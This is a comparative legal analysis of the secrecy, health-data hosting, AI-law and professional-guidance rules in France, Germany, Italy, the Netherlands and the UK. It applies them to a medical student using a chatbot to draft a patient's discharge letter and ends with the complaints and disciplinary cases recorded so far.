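The French secrecy offence covers anyone who learns a secret through a profession, a post or a temporary assignment, which would include an exchange student. Article L. 1111-8 of the Public Health Code also requires a supplier that stores records from patient care on a hospital's behalf to have a health-data hosting certificate, and the current standard requires it to keep the data in the European Economic Area. Hosting without a certificate is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

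A chatbot company that keeps the man's notes for 30 days is probably hosting them. This is less clear if it deletes them as soon as the letter is finished. The rules exempt companies that hold data briefly to enter, format or digitise them, but an LLM that summarises ten pages of notes does more than format them. A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a certified host. The Lisbon university could object that it signed its contract under Portuguese law, and the GDPR has no rule for deciding which country's additional health data rules apply. Relying on this objection would be risky because the records come from a French hospital.

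French guidance covers a task close to the student's own. Haute Autorité de santé's *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2026), a guide from the national body that assesses the quality of care, uses the example of a discharge document for a patient moving from an emergency department to a care home. It advises professionals to tell the system who will read the document, which format to follow and which records to use, and to review the text before validating it. For any system that is open on the internet or lacks a guarantee of confidentiality, the guide bars information that could identify someone even indirectly. Its example lists names, initials, dates, addresses, and telephone and social security numbers as details to remove. Removing only these would not always satisfy the rule, since a man in his forties with a rare disease could still be recognisable.

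The guide advises professionals to paste generated text one paragraph at a time, checking for errors in units and for drug names that resemble each other, such as cefuroxime and ceftriaxone. It also asks them to keep doing some of the work without AI, so that they can cope when the system fails. This is a good reason for students who have written few discharge letters to write the first several without AI.

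*Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed draft guide from France's health authority and its data protection authority, CNIL, covers assistants that draft medical reports. It treats the body that decides to use the system as the controller, and holds the health professional fully responsible even for work done with AI. Each recommendation is labelled to distinguish legal obligations from good practice, which should help hospitals that cannot do everything at once. The consultation ran from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP). Mondaq's *The CNIL and the French National Authority for Health join forces* (2026) reported that the final text was due in the second quarter, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

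The draft addresses professionals and health facilities, so students have to rely on their supervisors to apply it. Hospitals still have a reason to take the subject seriously, because the Haute Autorité de santé has included two criteria on AI in its hospital certification since September 2025.

It is unclear whether the man has a legal right to know about the chatbot. In a leaflet for patients, Haute Autorité de santé (2026) states that professionals must tell patients when they use AI in their care. The Public Health Code specifically requires this only for medical devices that learned from large amounts of data, and a chatbot that drafts letters is often not a medical device. Under the GDPR, the hospital's general privacy notice may be enough. The student's supervisor can settle the matter by telling the man about the chatbot.

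### Germany: one criminal rule, many hospital laws

Under Section 203 of the German Criminal Code, a doctor does not disclose a secret by sharing it with someone who is training for the profession under her, so a student may read a patient's notes. The student can be punished if she discloses what she learned on the ward. Since a reform in 2017, doctors may also share secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires. They must make sure that the provider has promised secrecy, and they commit an offence if they fail to do so and the provider then discloses the secret.

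The supplier of the Lisbon chatbot has made its promises to the university and does no work for the German hospital, so pasting the notes probably breaks section 203 unless the man has released his doctors from secrecy for this purpose. It is unclear whether a person has "disclosed" a text that only software has processed, but that defence is unreliable because the supplier's staff could have opened the chat. Prosecution normally requires a complaint from the patient, so it is unlikely if he never hears about the chatbot.

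The hospital needs more than a contract to approve the tool. Since July 2024, section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code has required cloud services that handle health data for hospitals and practices in the statutory health system to hold a C5 attestation, which is based on security criteria from the Federal Office for Information Security. These services may process the data in the EU or in a country whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate. The attestation serves much the same purpose as the French hosting certificate, but a supplier that has one does not automatically have the other.

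German states also have their own hospital laws, which differ. Until 2022, Bavaria allowed only other hospitals to process most medical data on a hospital's behalf, which would have ruled out sending that data to a commercial chatbot. Bavaria's hospital law also lets hospital doctors use patient data for training within the hospital, so a teacher in Munich has an express legal basis that a colleague in another state may lack. Catholic and Protestant hospitals follow data protection rules made by the churches, which have their own supervisory authorities. If a student moves from a university hospital to a Catholic one in the same city, a different regulator may therefore handle any data protection mistake she makes.

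Guidance is similarly spread out. In May 2024 the conference of German data protection authorities published general advice, not specific to medicine, for organisations choosing AI systems. The conference prefers closed systems, in which the organisation keeps control of the data, and recommends that employers provide work accounts so that staff do not use private ones. Seventeen regional medical chambers supervise doctors, whose professional codes include a duty of secrecy. Students are not normally full members, so in the Munich case the chamber could discipline the supervising doctor but not the student who pasted the notes.

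### Italy: the patient's right to know

Italy has had its own AI law, Law 132/2025, since 10 October 2025. Article 7 of the law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), gives patients the right to be informed about the use of AI. Medical professionals always make the decisions about care, and the systems must be reliable and periodically checked. *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), a circular from FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' orders, drew this article to the attention of the presidents of the local orders.

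In Bologna, somebody should tell the patient about the chatbot before the student uses it, even if the hospital has approved it. Article 7 does not specify who tells him, in what form, or what happens if nobody does. It makes no exception for administrative tasks, so it seems to cover a tool used only to word a letter. A hospital might object that, under Article 3(5), the law adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. That objection seems weak, because it would leave little of the patient's right.

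Article 13 also limits professionals in general to using AI for supporting tasks. Human intellectual work must predominate, and professionals must tell the client in clear and simple language which AI systems they used. A letter written almost entirely by the chatbot would probably still be lawful, because the service the patient receives is the whole treatment, not just the letter. A student is not yet a professional, so the duty falls on the doctor who signs the letter.

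The law gives researchers more freedom to reuse patient data than it gives teachers. Under Article 8, public and non-profit bodies, and companies in joint projects with them, may reuse health data without direct identifiers to develop AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment. They need no further consent from patients and can inform them through a general notice on a website. They must notify the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and may start after 30 days if it has not blocked the project. A medical school that wants to use discharge letters to create virtual patients is not clearly doing this kind of research.

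Italy's data protection code gives schools another route to using special-category data, because it lists university education among the matters of substantial public interest that can justify it. But a law, regulation or general administrative act must also specify which data the school may use and what it may do with them.

Italy also divides supervision. Article 20 names the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency as the AI authorities, and the Cybersecurity Agency carries out inspections and imposes penalties. The Garante keeps its powers over personal data, so it would handle the breach if the student used the chatbot without the hospital's approval.

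### The Netherlands: approved tools only

Dutch law on treatment contracts lets a doctor share information without the patient's consent only with people directly involved in the treatment, and only as far as they need it. A student on the ward team fits this description. A hospital's software supplier fits it less clearly, so Dutch practice applies a "derived" duty of secrecy. In an answer to parliament from the 2021–22 session, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government said that people who learn of treatment data through their jobs, such as IT workers, must follow the same rules as care providers. The answer predates ChatGPT, but its reasoning fits the staff of a chatbot company under contract to a hospital, though it is much harder to apply to a company whose only customer is a university in Lisbon.

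Sector guidance is stricter than the law. VGN (2025), the association of Dutch disability-care providers, tells staff to use only chatbots that their organisation has approved, and never to enter personal or medical data. Staff who have entered such data should report it as a data breach.

Read literally, this advice would stop the student from pasting the notes even into an approved chatbot. Hospitals need not follow advice written for disability care, and a hospital in Utrecht could lawfully approve a drafting assistant inside its record system if the assistant complies with the GDPR and the NEN 7510 security standard. But the simple rule suits a care worker using a general chatbot, because she does not have to judge whether a note is anonymous. The student should ask whether the hospital has approved the tool and, separately, whether the approval covers patient data.

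The health inspectorate could step in if a drafting tool led to unsafe letters. It can intervene when care is inadequate or when weaknesses in the process make avoidable harm too likely, according to another government answer published by the Tweede Kamer.

### The United Kingdom: outside the AI Act

The UK left the EU before the AI Act existed, so UK medical schools face neither its ban on inferring emotions nor its rules for high-risk systems, which cover marking. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions. An organisation may let software alone make a significant decision about someone if it informs them, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply where the decision relies on special-category data. A British medical school therefore has more freedom than a French one to let software fail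 a trainee, though equality law still forbids discriminatory marks.

For patient records, the differences are smaller. The UK applies its own version of the GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. It has no general crime of breaking medical secrecy. Judges developed the duty of confidence case by case, and doctors usually rely on the patient's implied consent to share information within the treating team. A discharge letter is part of the patient's care, so implied consent can extend to a drafting tool that the hospital controls. It probably does not extend to the Lisbon university's supplier. Under section 170 of the 2018 Act, knowingly or recklessly disclosing personal data without the controller's consent is an offence punishable by a fine. A student who pastes the notes after the hospital has told her not to could commit this offence.

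An NHS safety standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to assess and document the tool's clinical risks before approving it, under the supervision of a suitably trained clinician. Medical device law may also apply. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, NHS England says a product that summarises with generative AI is likely to be a medical device, and expects it to be in at least the lowest device class. The student isn't recording a consultation, but summarising a patient's notes is a very similar task. A general chatbot that its maker never offered for this purpose would be a poor choice.

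Local bodies can be stricter still. Pulse (2025), a magazine for family doctors, reported that practices in one area had been warned not to use AI until their local NHS board approved it. Students on placement in such practices may need a decision from a board they don't know about.

Under the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take with AI and should discuss its use with patients, including the uncertainties and the alternatives. The guidance also covers physician associates and anaesthesia associates but not students, so a visiting student has to rely on her supervisor and the hospital's policy. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Generative artificial intelligence* gives trainee family doctors separate advice, which builds on the college's statement about AI in training and exams.

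These rules may change. In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA recommended staged authorisation for new medical AI models, which would start under close supervision. According to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, a public source of safety information, and a proportionate way of telling patients when AI plays a part in their care. The government has promised a formal response. Only the recommendation on telling patients might apply to a general chatbot that falls outside device law.

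### Complaints and penalties so far

British regulators have started to receive complaints about clinicians who use AI. HSJ (2026), a health management magazine, reported that the General Medical Council received eight in 2025, each about a different doctor, and six more about five doctors in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the first eight after an initial check and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and fully investigated one of the five. These numbers are small for a regulator that receives thousands of complaints a year. It is unclear whether any of the cases involved a trainee or a chatbot.

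The clearest chatbot case is still the breach at the Dutch family practice. According to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), the chatbot was based on ChatGPT, and patients' information ended up on the technology company's servers. The Dutch data protection authority advised organisations that allow chatbots to make clear agreements with their staff.

British medical tribunals and Dutch disciplinary courts do not seem to have published any rulings about chatbots. French, German and Italian bodies may have dealt with such cases, since hospitals and professional orders settle many matters without publicity. Given what students in Grenoble admitted to entering into AI tools, the small number of known cases more likely means that misuse is rarely discovered than that it is rare.

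A WhatsApp case suggests how a tribunal might react if a doctor shared patient data with a chatbot. Pye (2026), in *Surgeon who sent wound photos on WhatsApp has suspension extended*, reports on a plastic surgery registrar in Bristol who sent photographs of a patient's open leg wound. The photographs came to light only because police searched his phone over an unrelated offence. In February 2026 a tribunal suspended him for six months because two images identified the patient, and a later hearing added a year because he had not engaged with the regulator. A chatbot differs from a recipient on WhatsApp, and a doctor who reported the mistake the same day could expect more lenient treatment.
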